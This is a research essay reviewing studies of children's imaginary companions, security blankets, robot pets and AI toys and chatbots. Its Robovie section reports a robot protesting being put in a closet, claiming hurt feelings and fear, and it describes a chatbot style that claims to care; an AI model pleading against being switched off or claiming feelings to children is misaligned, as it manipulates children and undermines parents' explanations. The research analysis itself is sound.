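The imaginary friends children describe are far odder than the cheerful characters that toy companies write. Taylor and Mottweiler describe Dipper, an invisible flying dolphin who lived on a star, and Nobby, a 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle whenever the child wanted to talk things over. Some children had many companions, each for a short time, while others kept one for years.

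Many imaginary companions are bossy, argue, talk too loudly or turn up when they feel like it, although adults tend to assume they will be loyal and agreeable. "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair," one child complained. In *Imaginary Companions in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Davis, Simon and colleagues, 2018), 8 of the 18 parents in the non-autistic group who answered the question said their child disliked something about the companion, while no parent of an autistic child did.

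Carlson suggested in the 2004 release that inventing a troublesome imaginary companion lets children practise handling conflict where nothing is at stake. Gleason's *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* (2017) makes a related argument, that children can rehearse events from real relationships without the immediate feedback a real partner gives. An AI toy does give immediate feedback, and its maker has usually instructed it to be nice, so it is hard for a child to practise standing up to a bully with one.

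Children don't always control the companions they invent. For *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children*, Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani (2023) interviewed 34 children aged six to nine in Mashhad, Iran. One boy locked troublesome companions in his toy basket. Another said, "They don't bother me because I control them, and I write their story." A seven-year-old girl's companion urged her to say bad things to her father when he shouted, but she refused because it would hurt his feelings. But another girl's companions frightened her at night with snakes and spiders, and a boy said his kept nagging him and got on his nerves.

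The girl who refused her imaginary companion was settling an argument with herself. If an AI toy told her to shout at her father, her parents would rightly blame the company.

### Equals and dependants

Tracy Gleason, an American psychologist, interviewed the mothers of 78 preschool children and found that the children played with invisible friends but looked after toys they had personified. A toy often became a companion when the child first got it, while mothers thought invisible friends began by meeting a need for a relationship.

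The kind of relationship a child has with an imaginary companion may matter more than whether the child has one. Gleason and Kalpidou, in *Imaginary Companions and Young Children's Coping and Competence*, interviewed 72 children aged three to six and their mothers about how the children coped with problems. Children with and without companions coped in much the same ways, and it made no difference whether the companion was a toy or invisible. But children who treated the companion as an equal chose more constructive ways of coping, and their teachers rated them more socially competent.

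An AI toy fits neither pattern well. It has the body of a toy that a child would normally look after, but it can supply facts she doesn't know and never needs feeding. Makers sometimes give such a toy the role of a teacher or a wise friend, which reverses the usual relationship between a child and a toy bear. Socially able children may simply be the ones who imagine equal friendships, so Gleason and Kalpidou's findings don't show that the toy should behave as an equal.

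### Understanding other people

The most important claim for imaginary companions is that children who have them tend to understand other minds better. It began with Taylor and Carlson's *The Relation between Individual Differences in Fantasy and Theory of Mind* (1997), a study of 152 three- and four-year-olds. The researchers asked about the children's fantasy lives and a week later tested the children on false belief, perspective-taking and the difference between how things look and what they are. Children with the richest fantasy lives did better. The 2004 study drew its 100 children from these 152 and found that theory of mind at age four predicted how well a child understood emotions three years later.

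Davis and colleagues got a different result with 159 five-year-olds. They gave the children six standard theory-of-mind tasks, asked each child to describe a best friend, and collected behaviour ratings from mothers and teachers.

| Measure | No companion | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remarks about the best friend that concerned the friend's mind | 12.6% | 29.6% |
| Theory-of-mind tasks passed, out of 6 | 3.96 | 4.23 |
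| Rating for considerate behaviour, out of 10 | 7.87 | 8.34 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically reliable. Children with companions were more likely to go beyond details such as hair colour and bicycles and say something like "He's kind when I hurt myself". They were no better at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, and adults did not rate them as significantly kinder or better behaved.

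One explanation is that the two teams tested different things. Davis and colleagues point out that the 1997 tasks focused more on seeing things from another viewpoint, whereas theirs dealt mostly with beliefs. Another explanation is that the ability to reason about minds is separate from the habit of thinking about them. This fits the finding that children's descriptions of friends were unrelated to their test scores. If it is right, a companion may affect how much attention children pay to minds without making them better at reasoning about them.

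Other studies that the team cites had similar results. In one, children described one of four nearly identical pictures so that an adult behind a screen could pick it out. Those with imaginary companions were better at naming the detail that mattered, such as the clown's green collar, but no better when they were listening. In another, children with companions told richer stories despite having no advantage in language. *Individual differences in children's private speech* (2013) similarly reports that their private speech has turned further inward. All of these tasks depend on what a child says without much prompting. A toy that does half of the talking could plausibly affect that more than it affects a score on a false-belief test.

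Many autistic children find social understanding and pretend play difficult, but some still create imaginary companions. In the 2018 study, parents reported a companion for 16% of 111 autistic children and 45% of 104 non-autistic children. The autistic children's companions were more often toys (61% against 30%) and appeared later, but parents in both groups described the companions as having minds to about the same degree. For *Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, Davis, Slater and colleagues (2022) surveyed 124 parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12, and 49% reported that their child had had a companion at some time. These children were older than those in the 2018 study, so they had had longer to invent one.

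Parents rated children with a companion at an average of 65.6 for theory of mind, on a scale from 21 to 84, and the other children at 56.0. For social skills, the averages were 88.3 and 72.0, on a scale from 35 to 140. Children with a companion did not have more close friends, but they were more interested in making some. These gaps are larger than any in the British study, and a likely reason is that the same parent both reported the companion and rated the child's skills. A parent who notices an invisible friend may also notice, or overrate, other signs of social interest. Judging by the paper's statistics, the main comparisons also used only about 40 of the children. The results give no reason to discourage an autistic child from having an imaginary companion, but they are too weak to support selling AI companions for autistic children.

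### Whether the companion or the skill comes first

Speaking for a companion could train a child to think about minds. A child who already thinks about minds could also be more likely to invent a companion, or something else, such as a talkative family, could encourage both. Davis and colleagues note that the five-year-olds' companions had lasted 25 months on average, probably longer than many of the school friendships the children described. Thinking about those friends is therefore unlikely to have led the children to invent companions, but the children might have been attentive to minds before they had the friends or the companions.

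In *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status* (2016), Moriguchi, Kanakogi and colleagues showed 19 Japanese infants, at an average age of eight and a half months, videos in which a hand or a mechanical claw reached for one of two toys. An eye tracker recorded whether the infant looked at the target toy before the hand or claw arrived, which would suggest that the infant expected the hand or claw to have a goal. When the children turned four, their parents filled in a questionnaire about imaginary companions.

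Infants who anticipated the claw better tended to have more kinds of companion at age four. The standardised coefficient was 0.57 (0 means no relation), with a 95% credibility interval from 0.17 to 0.89. The researchers had expected anticipation of the human hand to predict this too, but it didn't. They suggest that some infants are especially ready to see goals in things that aren't people, and that this later helps them give a toy a personality.

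The idea is appealing, but there is very little data behind it. Of the 19 children, four had no companion, 11 had only a personified object, and four had both a personified object and an invisible friend. The result depends on how the eight children in the first and last groups differ from the other 11. Moriguchi's team also cite evidence for the opposite direction, a 2014 study by Angeline Lillard and Robert Kavanaugh in which having a companion at age three predicted better false-belief performance later. They conclude that each probably helps the other. That is possible, but neither study shows how much of the link each direction explains.

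Family background is a plausible third cause. The British children with companions came from slightly better-off homes. *Prevalence of imaginary companions among Chinese children aged 4 to 6 years* studied 266 children and found more companion play in the highest income group than in the lowest. Moriguchi's team cite another Japanese study in which children were more likely to have a companion if their parents had talked to them more about thoughts and feelings a few years earlier, when they were infants. Such talk could easily improve a child's social understanding whether or not she invents a friend.

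### The dispute over pretend play

The same problem affects research on pretend play as a whole. In a 2013 review, Lillard and her colleagues considered whether pretending is essential to development, one of several routes to the same skills, or a by-product of whatever does drive development, such as attentive adults. They thought the research on language and managing emotions was too thin to choose between these possibilities. They were more sceptical about theory of mind, because sound studies had conflicting results on whether it even correlated with pretend play, and some early gains from training in pretend play did not reappear when the testers didn't know which children had received it.

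Their critics defended different positions. Harris and Jalloul proposed a threshold, while Deena Weisberg, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff objected to criticizing studies one at a time when positive results kept appearing across different methods and settings. This argument would be strong if each study had its own flaws, but it is weaker if many shared one, such as testers who knew what result to hope for. Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik proposed, more narrowly, that pretending exercises children's reasoning about what would happen if things were different. This seems the most useful reply because an experiment could measure that skill.

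Lillard has since considered the reverse explanation. In a 2015 paper with Rebecca Dore and Eric Smith, she suggested that theory of mind may be useful to children partly because it makes social pretending possible.

The training experiments in this dispute mostly involved adults leading children in pretend play for a few hours. A child chooses a companion and keeps it for months, so failed training doesn't show that companions have no effect. To test that, researchers would have to assign some children to have one. Davis, King and colleagues (2022) tried this in *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me*, with nine English schoolchildren aged four to six who, according to their parents, had never had a companion.

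A researcher met nine children in their school library and encouraged each of them to make up a friend. At later sessions the children drew their friends, talked to them on a plastic phone and played with a box of invisible toys. After 12 weeks all nine reported a companion, and seven still had one six months after that. One companion, Zoe the mole, had 44 babies, who had grown into toddlers by the next interview. Another, a rainbow horse called Rosie, was the fourth player in the family's board game. Chloe's companion woke her at half past two in the morning and told her to go to sleep, which suggests the new companions could be as difficult as any other child's.

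The study had no control group and measured no gain in social skills. The same researcher who had suggested the friends also asked whether they still existed, so some children may have said yes to be polite. The study does suggest that a proper trial is possible, and it shows how easily an adult's suggestion shapes what children invent. Most of the nine children chose animals, probably because the researcher had offered animals as an option and the children copied one another. In a comparison group, seven of nine children had invented human companions unprompted. A toy that comes with a name and a life story is a much stronger suggestion than the researcher's.

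### Loneliness, only children and other cultures

Studies of ordinary groups of children mostly contradict the common belief that children with imaginary friends are shy and have few real ones. Taylor and Mottweiler report that children with companions tend to be less shy and more outgoing than other children. According to earlier research that Davis and colleagues cite, children do not invent companions to compensate for failing to find friends, and they describe playing with a companion much as they describe playing with a friend who likes them back.

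The Iranian interviews seem to show the opposite. A six-year-old girl said her mother wouldn't give her siblings, so she had found a friend who became like a sister. A boy said his companion Reza first came after a frightening car accident, and a girl talked to hers in her room when her parents argued. The researchers interviewed only children who had a companion and no siblings, so they can't tell whether such children are lonelier than others. The two sets of findings are compatible if companions fill time spent alone, since even a popular child without siblings can spend long, dull afternoons alone.

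This distinction matters for products sold as a cure for loneliness. A child who invents a companion to fill an empty hour is coping well and may not need a device. One girl in Mashhad said her companion got her to watch less television and use her tablet less. Rejection by classmates is a different problem, and the evidence on imaginary companions gives no reason to think a talking toy would solve it.

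Most of the research comes from Western countries. Adams, Stanford and Singh (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends*, report a study by J. Bradley Wigger of 443 children aged four to eight, in which 5% of children in Nepal and 34% in the Dominican Republic had a companion, the lowest and highest rates. Moriguchi and Todo (2018), in *Prevalence of Imaginary Companions in Children*, combined many studies and found that Western children were more likely than Japanese children to report invisible friends, but that the totals did not differ when personified objects were included. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*, cite a similar pattern among Chinese five- and six-year-olds, of whom 26% had a personified object and 14% an invisible friend. Where children's imaginary companions are mostly toys, a talking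 toy would compete more directly with the pretend play they already do.

Some of the variation may reflect what children feel able to admit. The 2026 paper also cites research in which Mexican parents approved of such play less than American parents did. Adams and colleagues object more fundamentally that calling these friends imaginary assumes they aren't real. When the researcher Antonia Mills tried to compare American children's companions with those of Indian children, adults in India told her that children there had no need to make up friends because they didn't play alone. They said some children did speak to invisible companions, whom the adults understood as spirits or memories of a past life. A family that thinks this way would answer no to a question about pretend friends. The objection applies mostly to invisible people, since Adams and colleagues treat a teddy bear with a personality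 as simply pretend play.

### How companions end

Carlson said in 2004 that children lose interest in companions much as they do in toys or hobbies. Many companions go away, and the child may not remember when. Others are replaced by a new companion or by real friends who meet some of the same needs. The children in the 2004 study each described between one and 13 companions.

In the 1993 study, four of the 12 children at the second interview no longer played with their companion and wouldn't describe it. One had apparently forgotten it. Another explained that Tompy had been a good friend but was "defective" and had died, and would only discuss his new companion, a small mouse named Gadget who was in the room. The child seems to have coped with Tompy's death and found a new companion without any help.

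A nine-year-old in Mashhad worried when her companion stayed away and wondered where she would look if it never came back. Some companions last into adulthood. In the 2026 study, 11% of 291 British and Chinese adults said they currently had one, although the researchers recruited partly through social media and people with a companion may have been keener to take part. One Chinese participant had a rabbit doll that always listened but, when asked what was wrong with it, said it couldn't respond.

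### What a toy designer can take from correlations

These studies do not show that a talking AI toy is good for children's social skills. They found that children with imaginary companions think more about their friends' minds, but those children made up what their companions said. Even if inventing a companion improves social understanding, that doesn't mean a toy that supplies the words will do the same. AI toy companies hope to sell to children who have imaginary companions, and could easily use this research in their advertising.

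About a third of children reach seven without any companion that researchers could detect, and the five-year-olds without one passed nearly as many theory-of-mind tasks as the rest. Critics of AI toys therefore overstate the risk if they warn that children who stop speaking for their toy bears will lose the ability to understand people. Any harm is more likely to show up in how readily children mention what a friend thinks or feels.

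A trial could test for that downside directly. Researchers could randomly assign children who have no companion to invent one, receive an AI toy or carry on as usual, and ask them all to describe a best friend before and after. If inventing a companion caused half of the gap that Davis and colleagues found, a standard calculation from their figures shows that each group would need about 150 children for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, whereas the coaching study had nine children in total.

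Until someone runs such a trial, the correlations are most useful for deciding which children to test a toy on. Severson and Woodard asked 90 children aged five, seven and nine about their role play and about whether animals, machines and natural objects have thoughts and feelings. Those who often played with an invisible friend were more likely than the others to attribute minds to technology and inanimate nature. They may therefore also be the quickest to believe that a talking toy has feelings, whichever habit came first. A company could miss this if it tests its toy only on children who rarely play with invisible friends.

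## Controlled experiments on silent and responsive companions

Researchers can give a child a blanket, or take one away, more easily than they can give a child an imaginary friend, so the firmest evidence on what a silent companion does comes from experiments with comfort objects. Other researchers have compared stuffed animals with robots and screen characters that respond to the child, and in 2025 a team compared two ways for a chatbot to talk to young adolescents. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they are better evidence of children's immediate reactions than of their development.

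### Children with and without their blankets

People don't reliably remember whether they were attached to a blanket or other object as children. In his encyclopedia entry *Security Objects*, the American psychologist Richard Passman cites a 1982 study of college students and their mothers, in which 24% of the pairs disagreed about whether the student had ever been attached to an object. A year later, 18% of the students contradicted their own earlier answers.

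In 1975, Passman and P. Weisberg observed young children in an unfamiliar playroom with either their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy or nothing. Children attached to their blanket did about as well with it as others did with their mother. They played and explored more, and cried less, than children who had a hard toy or nothing. Children who were not attached to a blanket got no help from having one and adapted rather poorly.

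The comfort therefore depended on the child's history with the object as well as on how it felt to the touch. A new AI toy has no such history, even if it is plush, and a robot with a plastic shell isn't soft either. A device that clips onto a child's old bear is more likely to provide comfort, provided its voice doesn't spoil whatever the child was attached to.

Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000), in *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, tested the same idea at a medical examination. They randomly assigned 64 three-year-olds, some of them attached to a blanket, to undergo four routine procedures with their mother, a blanket, both or neither. For the attached children, the blanket reduced distress as much as the mother did, based on behaviour and physical measures such as heart rate. Having both was no better than having one. With only about eight children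 in each combination of condition and attachment, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between blanket and mother.

If a mother adds no comfort once a child has her blanket, a talking toy may not add much either, at least when the child is only mildly upset. Additional comfort could help more when the child is badly frightened, since Passman reports that a blanket can then be less effective than the mother. But his experiments provide no evidence that a voice would make up the difference.

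The experiments don't show that a source of comfort has to be silent. According to Passman, seeing or hearing a comfort object seems to be enough to soothe a child, and films, photographs and sound recordings of the mother also help children settle. Unlike a synthetic voice, though, those recordings were of someone the child knew and loved.

Passman and J. S. Halonen surveyed the mothers of almost 700 American children in 1979. At 18 months, 60% of children were at least mildly attached to a blanket, compared with 57% at 39 months and 16% at 63 months. An AI toy marketed for ages three and up therefore reaches many children who are still attached to a blanket and many more who no longer are.

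*Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* found that a child's attachment to a blanket was unrelated to how secure the child's attachment to the mother was, which may reassure parents who worry that clinging to a blanket means something is wrong at home. When the researchers separated children from their mothers, those who were "avoidantly" attached to her (a pattern in which a child tends not to turn to the mother for comfort) and also had a blanket stayed longer than the rest, possibly because they relied on the blanket for support. If so, the children who rely most on a comfort object could include some who find people less comforting, and a company that measures success by hours of use would count their heavy use as a success.

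### Refusing an exact copy

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested whether children would accept an identical replacement for a comfort object. They showed children a scientific-looking machine that supposedly copied anything. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen supplied the duplicates.

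Children were less willing to accept a replacement for a comfort object than for a favourite toy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of them refused to let a machine copy their comfort object, and that most of those who agreed wanted the original back. In a second experiment, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but did not do so for another kind of valuable object. Hood and Bloom concluded that young children become attached to particular individuals, regardless of how those individuals look or feel.

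The same machine later appeared to duplicate a live hamster. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom found that five- and six-year-olds expected the second hamster to have more of the original's physical properties than its memories.

These results suggest that a company can't simply send a replacement when an AI toy breaks. It could load the old toy's memories into a new body, but a child might still see a stranger who knows her name. A software update does the opposite, keeping the toy's body but changing how it talks. The copying experiments don't cover that case, but Winnicott's rule that only the child may change the object implies that it would go badly.

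### Looking after a toy in wartime

A soft toy may also help by giving a child something to look after. After the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, Sadeh, Hen-Gal and Tikotzky (2008), in *Young children's reactions to war-related stress*, tested the Huggy-Puppy intervention, which gave children a stuffed dog to care for. In one experiment, they randomly assigned kindergarten-age children to receive a dog or not. Two months later, 71% of the children with a dog were free of severe stress reactions, compared with 39% of 101 children without one, according to Reuters Health's *Stuffed animals may ease war-related stress in kids*.

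This is a large difference for a cheap toy. But the parents who rated the symptoms knew whether their child had been given a dog, so some may have reported improvement because they hoped for it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the toy from the effects of the attention and explanation that came with it. Children who were more attached to the dog and more involved with it did better, which fits the idea that caring for it helped, but less distressed children might also have had more energy for the game.

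An AI toy usually offers to look after the child. A designer could instead write a character that needs looking after, but a toy that describes its own fears could frighten a child who has just been through a war.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

AIBO was a robot dog from Sony that cost around $1,500. It could walk, search for a ball and kick it, and react to people. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues had 80 children aged roughly three to six play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size, in an order that varied between children. Each child played briefly with each dog, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions. The session took about 45 minutes.

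In the interviews, children described the two dogs in much the same way, although the video recordings showed quite different results. On average, 66% attributed mental states to AIBO and 64% to the stuffed dog. The figures for social rapport, including friendship, were 76% and 82%, and about a quarter or fewer thought either dog was alive.

| What children did | Times with robot dog | Times with stuffed dog |
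|---|---|---|
| Tried to get a response, such as by telling it to kick a ball | 683 | 180 |
| Showed affection | 294 | 310 |
| Explored or inspected it | 221 | 150 |
| Flinched or acted warily | 143 | 1 |
| Hit, squashed or threw it | 39 | 184 |
| Made it move, make sounds or act | 20 | 207 |

All these differences except the one in affection are statistically reliable. The last row gives the most direct experimental evidence on whether the child or the toy invents the play. Children brought the stuffed dog to life about ten times as often as they did AIBO, presumably because AIBO already moved by itself. Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002) that children tend to have "a rich fantasy life" with a stuffed animal, while the robot's social cues might blur the line between real and imaginary.

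The children were also meeting an expensive, unfamiliar machine for the first time. A child who had owned AIBO for a month might have stopped flinching and started inventing adventures for it. Children were no less affectionate toward a toy when it responded to them, which counts against the idea that a responsive toy has to feel cold.

The difference in rough treatment is harder to interpret. Winnicott thought it important for an object to survive a child's attacks, and the children clearly felt freer to attack the stuffed dog. They may have been gentler with AIBO because they thought it could be hurt, worried about breaking it, or just found metal and plastic less tempting to squash.

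Kahn's team argued that AIBO might belong to a new category, neither alive nor lifeless in the ordinary sense. They wrote that asking children to choose might be like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Severson and Carlson (2010) suggest that children may instead act as if a robot had a mind without believing that it does. In the interviews, children credited a stuffed toy with nearly as many thoughts and feelings as the robot, and they were surely pretending at least part of the time. This gives the idea some support, although pretence explains the flinching less well.

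A later experiment compared AIBO with a real dog. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that nearly half of the children gently petted the robot despite its metallic surface, and that they were no more willing to say it was all right to hit the robot than the real dog. Older children tended to see the robot as less real.

### A dog to sleep with and a dog to play with

Responsiveness has some appeal that a stuffed animal lacks. *The Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute* (Aguiar, 2016) includes two studies, done with Marjorie Taylor, that compared a stuffed pug with a virtual pug from Nintendogs, a video game in which players feed, wash and pet a dog. Children met both dogs, then watched a video of a child who supposedly owned both and guessed which dog each of the child's statements was about.

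In the first study, 16 children could choose one dog or say it might be either, and they often said either. They linked hugging and sleeping to the stuffed dog, but their other answers showed no clear pattern. In the second study, 33 children had to choose one dog.

| What the child in the video said about the dog | Chose stuffed dog | Chose virtual dog |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging it makes me feel safe | 27 | 6 |
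| I like to sleep with it at night | 27 | 5 |
| It protects me | 25 | 8 |
| I love it | 24 | 9 |
| It keeps me company when I'm lonely | 23 | 10 |
| I tell it my secrets | 18 | 13 |
| It's a really good friend | 15 | 17 |
| It entertains me | 9 | 24 |
| It makes me laugh | 8 | 24 |
| It always wants to play, even when I'm busy | 7 | 26 |

Children associated the silent dog with love and safety and the responsive one with fun, and they split almost evenly on friendship and secrets. But all 16 children in the first study picked the responsive, virtual dog when they could choose one to play with for three minutes. A toy company that tests its products by asking children which they want to play with would conclude that they prefer the responsive toy, though they might well choose differently at bedtime.

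Aguiar suggests that programming may hinder a relationship by reducing the child's creative control. But the virtual dog was also an image that children couldn't cuddle. A talking plush toy combines a soft body with responses, so we can't predict from this experiment which set of feelings it would attract. The children were probably also more used to stuffed animals. In the first study, 11 of the 16 had a stuffed dog at home and none had the game console.

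Another study with 30 children aged five to eight replaced the dogs with pictures of a virtual child, a doll, a real child and a child on a video call. Children rated the doll above the virtual child for love, companionship and sharing private thoughts. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was specific to dogs, although this study has the same problem of comparing something on a screen with something a child can hold.

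### The robot that didn't want to go into the closet

AIBO and the virtual pug couldn't hold a conversation. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged nine, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that seemed to converse on its own. A hidden person controlled it throughout. When an interviewer later mentioned this possibility, 81% of the children rejected it.

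Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, and asked the child to move a ball out of its way. It complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange. Most children (58%) didn't correct the mistake, often out of politeness or awkwardness, and one explained that they had only just met Robovie. Robovie then played a guessing game and asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. "You're just a robot," the experimenter replied. The robot said that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway. A 50-minute interview followed.

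| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Overall, 54% of the children thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, while 98% objected to doing the same to a person and none objected to putting a broom there. Still, few children gave Robovie the full standing of a person. Only 14% thought that nobody should be able to own it, and 11% that nobody should be able to sell it. When asked whether it was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not".

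The study had no group that saw Robovie go quietly into the closet, so it can't show how much of the sympathy came from the pleading. The children heard an adult tell Robovie that it was just a robot, and heard Robovie contradict her. Most said afterwards that it had feelings. Even at 15, half would trust it with a secret. A toy that talks about its own feelings may therefore undo what a parent has explained, and this effect weakens with age but doesn't disappear.

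Children heard Robovie's complaint only once. A child who hears similar pleas from a toy every bedtime might learn to ignore them, or might find it harder each night to switch the toy off.

### Learning from a character that answers

The best evidence that responsive characters help children comes from teaching. In an experiment published in *Child Development* in 2022, Ying Xu and her colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a storybook from a conversational agent or a person, with or without questions during the reading. Questions improved children's understanding of the story, and the agent's questions had much the same effect as a person's.

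Aguiar reviews similar earlier work. Justine Cassell and colleagues built "virtual peers", screen characters to help African-American children move between everyday and academic language when learning science. Another team made a virtual character that helps autistic children practise conversation and cope with bullying. Who the character is may matter too. In a study by Alexis Lauricella and colleagues, toddlers learned how to put things in order better from a video taught by Elmo from *Sesame Street* than from one taught by a puppet they didn't know.

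These benefits are real, and they are evidence against the claim that a child gets nothing from talking to a machine. But in most of these studies, an adult chose the task, and it had a right answer and an end. A character can ask good questions about a picture book without promising friendship or filling a child's evening. The Elmo result came from toddlers watching a video, so it doesn't show that an AI tutor has to act like a friend, though a company could be tempted to use it to argue that a child should grow fond of a character first in order to learn from it.

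An object can comfort children and help them learn without any conversation. Passman reported in 1977 that having a blanket in an unfamiliar situation helped children who were attached to it learn.

### "I've got your back" or "AI doesn't experience feelings"

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) report the most direct test with young people of how a talking companion should describe itself. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, through an online research platform. Almost all of the adolescents (94%) had used a chatbot, and 58% had used a companion app.

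Each participant read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project. The language model GPT-4.5 wrote both, at 175 and 179 words. In the relational style, the chatbot said it cared, was proud of the student and had "got your back no matter what happens". In the transparent style, it said AI doesn't experience feelings, described what many students go through, and never used the first person. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the group.

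| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents (253) | Parents (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Adolescents chose for themselves and parents chose for their child. Parents were twice as likely as adolescents to pick the transparent style, although more than half preferred the relational one. The percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither and about 35 chose the transparent one.

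Each adolescent also rated the two chatbots on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues found reliable differences in every row except the last, helpfulness, where p was 0.082. They conclude that a transparent chatbot can seem less human and less close while remaining just as helpful, but their data don't support this well. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was statistically significant. The team's analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender, but a simple comparison of each adolescent's two helpfulness ratings would have been significant, because the published averages and spreads imply a t-value of at least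 3, when about 2 is enough. The safer reading is that the transparent chatbot seemed a little less helpful too.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical and 10 points is one standard deviation. They also averaged higher on similar scales for anxiety (51.3 versus 44.9) and stress (55.8 versus 51.6). Their friendships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms didn't differ reliably.

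The team describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the adolescents who preferred it had an average anxiety score of 51.3, which is close to typical for their age. The small group who preferred the transparent style stands out for being unusually calm. Ordinary 12-year-olds like the friendly chatbot, so a company can't assume that only a troubled minority will be drawn to it. The data also can't show whether poor relationships make the relational style more attractive, or whether something else, such as a parent's attitude to technology, affects both.

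The adolescents in this experiment judged somebody else's conversation in a survey of about 15 minutes, without chatting with a chatbot themselves. The closeness scores therefore measure how close the chatbot seemed to someone reading the conversation. Live conversation could strengthen the effect. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked to a relational chatbot for a week reported a stronger bond with it than people who used a non-relational one. Live conversation could also weaken the effect if phrases like "I'm always here" start to sound hollow with repetition.

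The two chatbots also differed in tone as well as in honesty about being a machine. The transparent one was stiffer, and cited research to a student who was upset. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that says it has no feelings and then talks warmly and directly about the student's day, so it can't show whether adolescents found the transparent chatbot less appealing because of its honesty or its stiffness.

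### Robots that admit to being machines

Experiments with robots come closer to isolating the effect of honesty. Caroline van Straten, Jochen Peter and colleagues studied children's reactions to a social robot that said it was a machine without human psychological capacities. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of this work, this transparency makes children see a robot as less human and reduces their trust in it and their emotional closeness to it.

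Whether this loss of trust is a drawback depends on what the trust is for. If a child trusts a toy less because she now knows that it can't care about her, her trust has become more accurate. But a tutor becomes less useful if she is less willing to believe its explanation of fractions. A single rating of trust, like the one in Kim's experiment, can't show which kind of trust has fallen.

Robovie's case suggests that consistency matters as well, because the adult supplied the disclosure and the robot denied it. A toy that says it is a machine on Monday and that it missed the child on Tuesday would also give her conflicting messages, but both would come from the same toy. Kim's experiment used only one short exchange, so it did not test whether the transparent chatbot could keep up its style over time.

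### How long the experiments lasted

None of these experiments gave children a conversational AI companion for several weeks and then measured their language, play or understanding of other people. Children spent a few minutes with the virtual pug, a quarter of an hour with Robovie and at most 45 minutes with AIBO. Sessions this short can show that a responsive companion changes what a child does during the session, but not whether a child who gets fewer chances to speak for a toy goes on to invent less elsewhere.

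The robots also differed from current AI toys. AIBO didn't converse, and people often spoke for the robots that did. MIT Media Lab's *Making new (robot) friends* describes how, in 2013, a researcher sat in the kitchenette of a Boston preschool and spoke as a fluffy robot named Mox, with her voice shifted to a higher pitch. These experiments may make later AI toys seem better than they are, because a hidden adult can notice that a child is upset or has misunderstood, while a language model working from a transcript may not.

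Longer trials are feasible. Aguiar describes a study in which school-age children without pets looked after a virtual dog in Nintendogs for three weeks. Their scores for empathy and for humane attitudes to animals rose, and 92% said the dog was like a real pet. Because the study compared these scores with the children's own earlier ones, the rise could partly reflect the children taking the same test twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

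The Huggy-Puppy studies had a proper comparison group and a two-month follow-up. In 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, researchers registered a new trial to test whether the type of doll changes how well the intervention works. *The HuggyPuppy Intervention for War-related Distress* (2023) describes a plan to give children aged three to eight one of five types of doll at random and ask their parents about symptoms three weeks later. The same design could compare a silent bear with a talking one, ideally with children who aren't living through a war and with someone other than their parents rating the symptoms.

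## Observations of children playing with AI toys

Researchers have only recently begun to watch children play with toys that run on language models. In spring 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, one of Curio's soft toys, at children's centres in London. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to encourage conversation. The researchers kept the study small to capture details that larger studies might miss and concentrated on disadvantaged areas, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

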